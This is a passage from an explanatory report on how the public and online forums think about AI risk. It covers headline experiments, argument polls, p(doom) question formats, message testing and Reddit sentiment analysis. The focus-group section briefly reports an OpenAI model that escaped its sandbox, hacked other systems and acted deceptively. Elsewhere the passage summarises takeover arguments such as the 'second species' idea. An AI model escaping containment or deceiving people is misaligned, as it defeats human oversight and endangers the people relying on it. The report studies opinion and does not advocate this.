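|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
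| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing. Only one of the other seven differences was negative, whereas all seven should have been if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

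A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of a treatment with no effect will be significant by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If the headlines had no effect, they should still have expected three or four significant results (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would have been 1 − 0.95^69, or 97%. The values in the adjusted column are higher to allow for this. Registering the hypotheses in advance also lets readers see how many tests there were, which they could not do if a researcher ran 69 and published only the best three.

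After the adjustment, the one result in favour of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, just misses significance (p = 0.051). A p-value of 0.049 would have meant almost the same thing, so a better reason to discount the result is that the June experiment, with more people, found a small rise instead. The May participants also rated present harms as more likely after reading about extinction, although that result is weaker still. If the fall was real, it may have been a contrast effect. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might give a biased hiring program a 6 for impact instead of a 7, without caring any less about it.

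Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though they were asked to suppose that the outcome had happened. Perhaps many people use the upper part of any scale for "very bad" and don't reserve the top for extinction. If so, rating scales may be bad at distinguishing people who expect AI's harms to be enormous from those who expect them to be merely serious.

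These results are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They don't settle whether concern about extinction takes up time that politicians would otherwise spend on those harms. A minister could remain just as worried about bias but have less time to work on it. Rating scales also let people give high marks to everything. The first two experiments asked for rankings as well, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction claim on the ratings.

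### Arguments with and without replies

An argument gives people a reason to worry about AI, while a headline mostly tells them that somebody is worried. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 experiment in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments on about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again.

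The arguments were summaries a few lines long. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists them with selected counterarguments. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that surpassed humans at both would come to dominate them. One reply is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not obviously dominate them.

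In the first round, participants also saw the counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The sample was tiny, but if people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later rounds, and estimates in those rounds rose overall.

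People's estimates ended up lower than they started, which is a little strange because an argument followed by a good reply should leave them roughly unchanged. One explanation is that people had already assumed there must be strong reasons for alarm and were disappointed by the ones they read. Another is that the counterarguments came last and went unanswered. A commenter on the post suggested adding a reply to them to see whether the estimates would rise again. Randomly assigning who sees the counterarguments would also help. The counterarguments differed between rounds, so something else about the first round may have contributed to the drop.

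In the main round of 500 people, without counterarguments, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average, excluding a dummy argument. Even the direction is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large between the number of people who raised their estimate and the number who lowered it roughly 7% of the time.

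The dummy argument makes the results even harder to interpret. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third from last at raising estimates but was rated the third most "compelling", though all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. People may have called it compelling because they agreed that AI will make music, whether or not they saw any threat in that. If so, the ratings don't measure what they were supposed to. Some answers made no sense under any interpretation. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

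With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is only suggestive. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes going wrong, such as people using AI to build catastrophic weapons or events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent came next. The least effective was the appeal to expert opinion, which cited experts who put the chance of such a disaster at figures such as 5%. Another commenter thought this was likely because many participants had started well above 5%, so learning what experts thought gave them reason to lower their estimates. Campaigners who cite such surveys to alarm people may therefore reassure some of them.

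### How the answer format changes p(doom)

Before reading anything, AI Impacts' participants had an average p(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. The median is the middle answer, and it is lower because a few very high answers pull up the average. For example, ten people who answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 12%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 86% would have the same average and median. Seven of those ten gave a figure below 24%, so the average is a poor description of what most of them think.

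The answers also depended on how people entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have suggested that small numbers were normal answers. Part of the gap could also come from how AI Impacts converted the ranges into single numbers. To calculate the average change, it treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%, compared with a midpoint of 15%. If it converted the starting estimates in the same way, that alone would have lowered them somewhat.

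People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place if you don't remember the number. Some of the 20% whose answers went up and the 15% whose answers went down may not have changed their minds.

Asking for odds instead of percentages can make a far larger difference. For a forecasting tournament on existential risks, 912 college graduates gave percentages, and their median estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have caused part of the drop, as several of them were very small probabilities. But percentages also push estimates up, because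 anyone who answers with a whole number between 1 and 99 can't express a chance below 1 in 100.

Neither format is clearly the right one. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, says there is very little research on how accurately people judge very low probabilities. If ten events each have a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, so nobody will learn whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was closer.

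Many people probably believe something like "it could happen, but I doubt it", and have no number in mind until somebody asks for one. A p(doom) from a poll then mostly expresses that belief in whatever format the pollster chose. Changes within a single format can still be meaningful, but a shift of 1.3 points looks small compared with the effect of the format.

### Jobs, children and extinction

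Campaigners care more about what will get people to act than about people's exact estimates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used maximum difference scaling, which, unlike ratings, makes people choose between messages. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. The person picked the most and least compelling of the four while thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and how often as least compelling.

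Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last of the six themes. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. One unpopular message, in which a speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without that message, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

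The method only ranks the themes against each other. Each question yields one "best" and one "worst", so a theme can gain only at the expense of others, and one of the six must come last even if all are persuasive. If everybody found a jobs message worth 9 out of 10 and an extinction message worth 8, nobody would prefer the extinction message when the two appeared together, and it would look like a failure. The test also had no group that read nothing, and it didn't record whether anyone signed or wrote anything. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the best-scoring theme might not produce the most letters to Congress.

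Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted a message that would mobilise people, and the article recommends a strategy that such groups could carry out. They had no obvious motive to make extinction look unconvincing, though, because they take it seriously themselves and hope that rules prompted by harm to children, such as safety tests before release, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

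### Did 2026 change the ranking?

Eleven months after the test, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with the ranking, because people can fear extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. The public backlash in 2026 was partly about lost jobs and data centres, which also suggests that concrete harms move people most.

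The polls fit poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for the ranking. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that nobody can relate an AI takeover to their own life. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Yet 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that most people had seen no sign of the danger in October 2025.

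Focus groups in the summer of 2026 support the simpler explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

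The July script failed, and expert opinion also did poorly in the AI Impacts poll. In both cases, people were more open to a danger they could picture than to someone's claim that a danger exists.

But Engagious changed several things between the rounds. In August, it added an admission to the script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim had failed because users didn't think AI was making them dumber, even though dependence is one of the most common worries people give about AI's effect on society. The published findings include no scores or group sizes, and the consultancy was looking for a script that would win support for regulation. The groups also did not show that extinction is now a more persuasive argument than jobs, because the successful script began with jobs,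 children and data centres and reached catastrophe only after the incident. Participants in July had supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Benefits and dangers together

The most useful experiment for studying the double-edged view would show people both a large benefit and a large danger, but such experiments are rare. The clearest example dates from March 2020, well before ChatGPT. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 US adults from NORC's panel. One group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither.

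Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. Their answers gave a score from 0 (most opposed to AI) to 4 (most supportive).

| What people read | Average support |
|---|---|
| Benefit only | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Danger only | 2.41 |

Only the difference between "benefit only" and "danger only" was statistically significant. Pictures had no effect by themselves, but they strengthened the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the benefit sentence with Siri and Amazon's Alexa to 2.22 among those who saw the danger sentence with villains from *Terminator* and *Avengers*.

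People who read both sentences supported AI about as much as people who read neither. Those who read both may have ignored them, or the sentences may have made AI seem more powerful without changing how much people liked it, as the warnings of September 2026 may have done. In the power-and-liking model, suppose the benefit sentence raises both liking and power by 1, while the danger sentence lowers liking by 1 and raises power by 1. Someone who reads both then likes AI as much as before but thinks it more powerful by 2, and so expects 2 points more risk and 2 points more benefit. They have moved towards the double-edged view, but if support depends on liking, their support score hasn't changed.

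Separate ratings of risk and benefit could have shown whether this happened, but Bingaman and colleagues didn't ask for them. Hoes and Gilardi did, but none of their groups read about both risks and benefits. Their public data could at least show whether extinction headlines also raised people's expectations of AI's benefits, which we would expect if the headlines made AI seem more powerful.

The optimistic message may be less persuasive now than it was in 2020. Engagious also tested a script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of the claims. If people hear both a hopeful and a frightening message but believe only the frightening one, they will become more negative about AI.

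### How long a shift lasts

In all these experiments, people answered within minutes of reading. Some studies of this kind report large changes. In 2023, 500 American and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50, read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate among people at a Harvard talk on the subject rose from 50% to 70%.

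Neither study had a comparison group that heard something else. People who answer a question, watch a warning and then answer the same question again can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change, and some will change them accordingly. Hoes and Gilardi avoided part of this problem by comparing people who had read headlines with people who hadn't, though readers could still have guessed the study's purpose.

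Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society much less favourably than before. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. Confidence in safety testing fell too, but the questions on testing were different before and after, which may explain the drop. It was unclear whether views on humans losing control of AI had changed, which is surprising given what the participants had read. Most of the other participants read neutral explanations of AI that either described it in human terms ("how they think") or avoided doing so, and this choice of words made little or no difference. What a text says about AI seems to affect opinions more than its style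 does, at least in the first few minutes after reading.

There are good reasons to expect such changes to fade. Just after people read about extinction, the thought of it influences their answers to almost any question about AI, but a week later they have other things on their minds too. Outside an experiment, people also hear replies, and the first AI Impacts round suggests that a few lines of counterargument can more than undo an argument's effect. Some of the effect may still last. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a systematic review which found that the effects of news framing last beyond the first exposure. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure duration itself, but it cites earlier research in which about half of the measured effects persisted.

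A small immediate effect could also grow through repetition. Suppose that reading extinction headlines once a month raises someone's rating by *d* each time, and that a share *r* of the accumulated change survives until the next month. After many months, the rating just after the latest headlines will be higher than at the start by

*d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *r*)

With *d* at 0.25, as in the June experiment, the total is 0.28 if a tenth of the change remains from one month to the next, 0.5 if half remains, and 2.5 if nine-tenths remain. On a five-point scale, a change of 0.28 would be barely noticeable, while 2.5 would take someone from 2 to 4.5. The formula assumes that the tenth set of headlines works as well as the first, which is doubtful. The experiments measure *d* but not *r*, so they can't show whether the public soon forgets or slowly becomes convinced.

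To estimate *r*, researchers would have to question the same people again after some weeks. They would also need a comparison group that had read nothing, because everyone will have seen other news about AI in the meantime. In a year like 2026, that news would probably influence people far more than five headlines would.

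## What people write about AI's future on online forums

Regular readers of online forums see arguments about AI far more often than participants in an experiment do, and they can reply. They also choose what to discuss, unlike people answering a poll. Researchers have used software to sort hundreds of thousands of forum posts by subject and mood, but the usual methods are bad at recognising the view that AI is both dangerous and beneficial.

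### What each forum takes for granted

r/technology and r/Futurology are broad communities where AI is one subject among many. Members can call AI overhyped without seeming to miss the point of the forum, so they argue about whether AI will change much at all, as well as whether the change will be good.

r/singularity takes its name from a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows. People go there to discuss when that might happen and what life would be like afterwards. In 2023 its comments about AI were more positive than those on r/technology or r/Futurology. Yet some enthusiasts wanted something more hopeful still, and founded r/accelerate as an alternative to forums they found too sceptical, among which Latin Times lists r/singularity.

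Newcomers to LessWrong who doubt that superhuman AI is possible have to defend that doubt. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the forum as one of many hubs in a wider culture that discusses "exponential" AI. Members often mention "paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, identifies two main ways members discuss AI's danger. It treats such stories as typical of one of them, which it calls "abstract AI risk".

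The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI for that reason. One post there, *AI as a Psychosocial Singularity*, argues that "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want AI as soon as possible, share a worldview in which AI could save the world or destroy it. It adds that people find it hard to keep both possibilities in mind, so they settle on one or swing violently between them. If that is right, some people who write only about doom or only about utopia believe both are possible, even though no single post of theirs shows it.

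A LessWrong thread on the page of a member called james oofou shows how optimists and pessimists often talk past each other even when both have a point. One commenter traced pessimism to a belief that humans are fragile, which nuclear weapons, ecological collapse and pandemics had made common long before AI. The same commenter admitted that the case for optimism was no better worked out. Roughly, it was that humans are clever and solve problems once they can't ignore them, and that even if 90% of the population died, the survivors might recover within a thousand years. Most forums would not consider that view optimistic. Someone replied that there are many detailed arguments for doom from AI with the wrong goals.

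In another online discussion, a pessimist argued that an AI with plenty of resources could wipe out humanity using today's technology, even if it couldn't cure diseases, because people need food and water every day and depend on long supply chains. The optimist replied that people who feared extinction seemed to be projecting human behavior onto AI. The pessimist's argument is a problem for the power-and-liking model, in which more power means more potential for both harm and good. If destroying is much easier than curing, people could believe that AI might kill everyone and still expect little benefit from it.

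### How software finds topics

Nobody can read 30,000 comments carefully, so researchers use a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject. BERTopic, which several of the studies below use, works roughly like this:

1. A language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. "Nobody's job is safe" and "they will replace us all" end up close together, although they share no words.
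2. A second program shortens the lists, to perhaps ten numbers each, while trying to keep similar comments close.
3. A third program looks for dense groups of comments and sets aside those that fit nowhere.
4. The software lists the words that are unusually common in each group, and a researcher reads the list and gives the topic a name.

In the last step, the software gives each word in a topic a weight of

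*f* × log(1 + *A*/*F*)

where *f* is how often the word appears in the topic, *F* is how often it appears in all topics together, and *A* is the average number of words per topic. Suppose that "job" and "the" each appear 50 times in a topic, and the average topic has 1,000 words. If "job" appears 60 times in all topics together and "the" appears 5,000 times, "job" gets a weight of about 144 and "the" gets about 9 (using natural logarithms). A researcher who sees "job", "replace" and "automate" at the top of the list can then call the topic "AI and jobs".

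Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method of finding topics, treats each text as a mixture of topics and looks for words that tend to occur in the same texts. In *Exploring Public Converse on AI via Reddit*, Chen, Khoei and Singh (2026) trained this model, BERTopic and a third model on data from AI-related subreddits, compared their performance, and then refined the topic descriptions partly with AI. Such comparisons are useful because the list of topics depends on the method as well as on what people wrote. But collecting only from AI-related subreddits misses nurses, teachers and artists who discuss AI among themselves.

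A topic also includes opposing views, such as "AI will take every job" and "AI won't take any jobs", so a large topic about jobs doesn't show that people fear losing them. Researchers add a second step to find out how people feel.

### How strong hope and strong fear become "neutral"

Sentiment scoring labels each text as positive, negative or neutral. The simplest scorers use a list of words with points attached. Suppose "wonderful" is worth +3, "cures" +2, "handy" +1, "annoying" −1, "disaster" −2 and "terrible" −3. The scorer looks up each word, adds the points and calls the text positive if the total is above zero, negative if below and neutral if zero. The table shows the results for three invented comments.

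| Comment | Positive points | Negative points | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could bring wonderful cures or a terrible disaster." | +5 | −5 | 0 | Neutral |
| "AI is handy but annoying." | +1 | −1 | 0 | Neutral |
| "The new model comes out on Tuesday." | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neutral |

The first writer holds something like the double-edged view, the second has mild mixed feelings, and the third has expressed no opinion. The separate columns for positive and negative points show these differences, but adding the points together hides them, as a single question does in a poll. Keeping the two totals separate would take no extra work.

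Newer scoring tools use a language model to read the whole comment and choose a label. They handle sarcasm and context better, but if the only choices are positive, negative and neutral, the first comment still has no correct label. The model may choose neutral or the label that matches whichever half sounds stronger.

AI models can miss most mixed opinions even when given a label for them. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) studied 230,576 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. They paid people to label a sample of posts as expressing trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither, then tested how well various AI models could reproduce those labels. The best model found 91% of the posts people had labelled as distrust, but only 15% of those labelled as both. It labelled 31% of the full dataset as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither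 and 1% as both.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that ambivalence is rare, or at least harder to detect. Difficulty of detection must explain part of the result. The model labeled 2,962 posts "both", but only half of its "both" labels were right in the test, so about 1,480 of these posts probably belonged in that category. The model also apparently found only two of the roughly 13 "both" posts in the test, or 15%. If it found the same share across all posts, the real total would be nearly 9,900, or about 4% of all posts. This estimate is very rough because the test contained so few "both" posts. The human labels may also understate ambivalence. Five people judged each post, and the researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three agreed. Posts that mix hope and fear may be especially likely to be discarded this way.

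Even a perfect count of posts that express "both" trust and distrust would not show how common the double-edged view is. Someone who writes that ChatGPT is usually right but sometimes makes things up expresses both without expecting AI to transform or destroy anything.

### Reddit in the months after ChatGPT

*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first large studies of this kind. The University of Rochester team searched Reddit for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence", and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, posted between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. They used BERTopic, a topic-modelling tool, to group the comments into 232 topics. The largest topic, with 1,488 comments, was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Another, with 581 comments, was AI and job automation.

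Topic names can mislead. "AI in Gaming and Strategy" was the second-largest topic and dominated r/wallstreetbets, a forum about trading shares. The topic's main words included "game", "play", "win" and "start", so some of the r/wallstreetbets comments may have been about playing the stock market.

Qi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to label the sentiment of each comment. They conclude that people tend to think AI can improve society. But of the ten subreddits with the most comments, five were more positive than negative and five were the reverse. The table shows six of them.

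| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Comments per author | More common sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | 2.5 | Positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | 1.3 | Negative |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | 1.5 | Negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | 4.9 | Negative |
| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | 1.4 | Positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | 2.4 | Negative |

r/singularity alone supplied a fifth of all the comments in the study, so the cheerful conclusion depends heavily on one community of enthusiasts. Had r/technology been as talkative, the overall result might have been negative. On r/aiwars, where people argue over AI art, authors wrote about five comments each, twice the average on r/singularity, so each of them counts for more in the totals.

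The best-known finding is that technical communities are more divided about AI than other communities. In the University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI*, Jiebo Luo, who led the study, attributes this to their members' knowledge of the subject and compares it to the split between Geoffrey Hinton's pessimism and Sam Altman's optimism.

Evidence on what people write about AI's future on online forums is limited. Qi and colleagues compared how often people used emotional words in seven "tech-centric" subreddits and three others. The tech-centric subreddits had about one more negative emotion word per 1,000 words than the others, and about one more positive emotion word per 1,800 words.

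Greater use of both positive and negative emotional words could mean that fans and critics are further apart, or that more people feel both ways at once. The "non-tech" group was an odd choice to represent the general public because it consisted of r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog popular on LessWrong. According to the university's summary, users of non-technical subreddits tend to see AI as a positive force, but two of those three subreddits were more negative than positive.

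### Work, products and safety

Forums about particular jobs come closer to ordinary opinion, because people join them to discuss their work. Ton's *AI as a threat?* analysed 72 such subreddits from 2009 to 2024, for occupations from actuaries to firefighters, and found both apprehension and enthusiasm. Many people feared that AI would replace them, while professionals increasingly used it and said it made them more productive. Those in jobs that need a lot of mathematics and problem-solving worried less about replacement. However, the apprehension and enthusiasm may come from different people, and a productivity gain is a smaller benefit to hope for than a cure for cancer.

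*In GPT we trust* (Fodor and Boncz, 2026) examined more than ten years of Reddit discussion about AI and work. Sentiment was mixed, but it became more positive after ChatGPT's release, as people wrote less about complete automation and more about AI helping workers. Fodor and Boncz blame influencers and sensational media for much of the fear, which is plausible, but the sentiment of a post can't show what influenced the person who wrote it.

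Many posts that mention AI are really product reviews. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI systems, from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts they scored, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Mood fell most sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, when the negative share rose by 16 percentage points. Many people were angry that they couldn't get access to R1.

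This helps explain why Pessianzadeh and colleagues found slightly more trust than distrust on Reddit over much the same period. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that they had lost a companion. Their posts were negative, but these users had relied on AI and liked it.

The creator of a mapping of Reddit posts from early 2026 on AI safety ran 40 searches, for terms such as "AI alignment", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs", and kept 6,374 posts after removing irrelevant ones. Software identified 23 interpretable topics, the largest of which contained only about 10% of the posts. The most negative posts were about immediate problems such as lost jobs, AI-generated spam and cheating in schools, rather than extinction.

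A more neutral sentiment score for posts about extinction doesn't mean people worry about it less, because the scorer measures tone. A calm explanation of why AI will probably kill everyone may score as more neutral than an angry complaint about spam.

### Why forums and polls differ

Forum posts are good evidence of which arguments circulate, when new ones appear and what replies they get, but not of what share of the public believes them. Concern about AI jumped in Pew's polls between 2022 and 2023, yet Fodor and Boncz found that Reddit's discussion of AI and work became more positive after ChatGPT. Both results can be right, because people who tried ChatGPT and were impressed had something to post about, while uneasy people who never tried it could still answer a pollster.

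Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that forums about AI systems attract early adopters and technically minded people. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found more distrust than trust in posts they attributed to the general public, but more trust than distrust in those from software developers and business leaders. Forum studies also usually count posts rather than people, so they give frequent posters more weight and leave out people who only read.

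Search terms also affect which posts researchers find. A search for "AI replace jobs" will find people worried about their jobs, and a search for "ChatGPT" will find many people asking why it has stopped working. Neither will find someone who writes that "the robots" will cure ageing.

Votes then change what readers see. If 10 alarmed comments get 50 upvotes each and 90 other comments get 2 each, the alarmed comments make up 10% of the total but receive 74% of the upvotes. LessWrong member gabrielrecc had an AI model sort *New York Times* readers' comments about the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, and "existential alarm" was the theme with the most upvotes. The upvotes show what appealed to the readers who voted, whom gabrielrecc describes as left-leaning, but not how many readers were alarmed.

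In a study of 455,634 Reddit posts about AI from 2005 to 2018, users engaged more with analytical posts than with emotional ones (Savela, Pellert and colleagues, 2025, *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*). It is unclear whether this pattern continued after ChatGPT and a much larger audience arrived.

Moderators also decide who gets to speak. The moderators of r/accelerate banned over 100 people with delusions, such as the belief that they had created a god with a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. Another person said, in a reply to Effective Altruism Forum member midtermist12, that r/philosophy had banned them for linking to a post that contained an AI-generated image and summary.

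Bots write some of the posts. Qi and colleagues removed bots by looking for repeated text, which would miss a modern chatbot that never repeats itself. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they can't reliably identify AI-written posts. Posts can also be partly human and partly AI-written. For example, midtermist12 used AI to help draft a post arguing that ideas should be judged on their merits, but insisted that the ideas in it were human.

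Machine-written posts could distort which subjects seem popular on a forum, as well as the number of posts. On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that many of the most discussed posts were about the agents' own identity, ethics and existence. If similar accounts became common on Reddit, a topic model would show more discussion of AI consciousness even if people had not become more interested in it.

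## Whether debate on forums changes minds

The members of a forum can be far more alarmed about AI than the public even if the forum has never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 9.5%. If 20 of the alarmed people and 9 of the others join a forum about AI risk, the members' average is 36%. If 6 of those 9 get tired of arguing and leave, the average rises to 44%. Someone tracking the forum would see it become more alarmed, although nobody had changed their mind.

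Forums may influence the people who argue there, the many more who only read, and those who never visit but come across forum ideas in books, news stories and polls. In each case, researchers have to separate the forum's influence from selection, meaning people's own choices about what to join, read and leave.

### When like-minded people talk

The classic evidence for group polarization comes from a 1969 paper by the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni. They reported that French secondary-school students, who mostly liked President de Gaulle and tended to dislike Americans, came to like him more after discussing him in small groups and to dislike Americans more after discussing them.

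Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. One is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, some of them new. The other is social comparison. People want to hold the views their group admires, so when they find that others are more alarmed than they had assumed, they become more alarmed too. If new arguments are the cause, a forum should affect newcomers most, because long-standing members have already heard most of them. Social comparison doesn't require arguments, so seeing other members' p(doom) figures, or which comments get the most upvotes, could be enough.

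Polarization could make the double-edged view either rarer or more common. In the power-and-liking model, someone who rates AI's power at 6 and their liking for it at −1 expects 7 for risk and 5 for benefit. If alarmed forum members only lower that person's liking to −3, the person will expect 9 for risk and 3 for benefit. But if they also convince the person that AI is more powerful, resulting in 8 for power and −2 for liking, the person will expect 10 for risk and 6 for benefit. Members of LessWrong and r/accelerate disagree about whether to welcome superhuman AI, but most of them take its power for granted, so time on either forum could convince a newcomer that AI is more powerful.

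### Inviting disagreement

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post opinions for others to argue against. Each poster explains their opinion in at least 500 characters and accepts that it may be wrong. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta" (Δ) and explain why. The forum had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

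*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 18,000 of these discussions, on all kinds of subjects, from 2013 to 2015. Even here, the original poster was not persuaded in about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers. The first two people to reply were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Challengers who went back and forth a little with the original poster succeeded more often, but those still arguing after five rounds had almost no chance.

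Successful replies tended to be longer and calmer than similar replies that failed, and they contained more links. They also shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post, perhaps because they raised something the poster hadn't considered. That fits the idea that new arguments change minds. Being outnumbered seems to matter less. Posters who faced more challengers were more likely to change their minds, but when Tan and colleagues compared lines of argument with the same number of replies, those with a single challenger succeeded more often than those with several.

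Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the replies to succeed. Early replies may do well because the best objections are often the obvious ones, which people make first. Calm replies may do well because the people who write them know more. Readers also don't always reward calm. In *The New York Times*, for example, they upvoted alarmed comments.

A delta also doesn't measure how much a view changed. Posters can award one for moving from "AI will certainly kill us" to "AI will probably kill us", or for dropping the idea altogether. Nobody checks whether they still hold the new view a month later. These posters had also asked to be argued with, so a 30% success rate is probably much higher than a stranger could expect in an ordinary thread about AI.

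### An evening at Harvard

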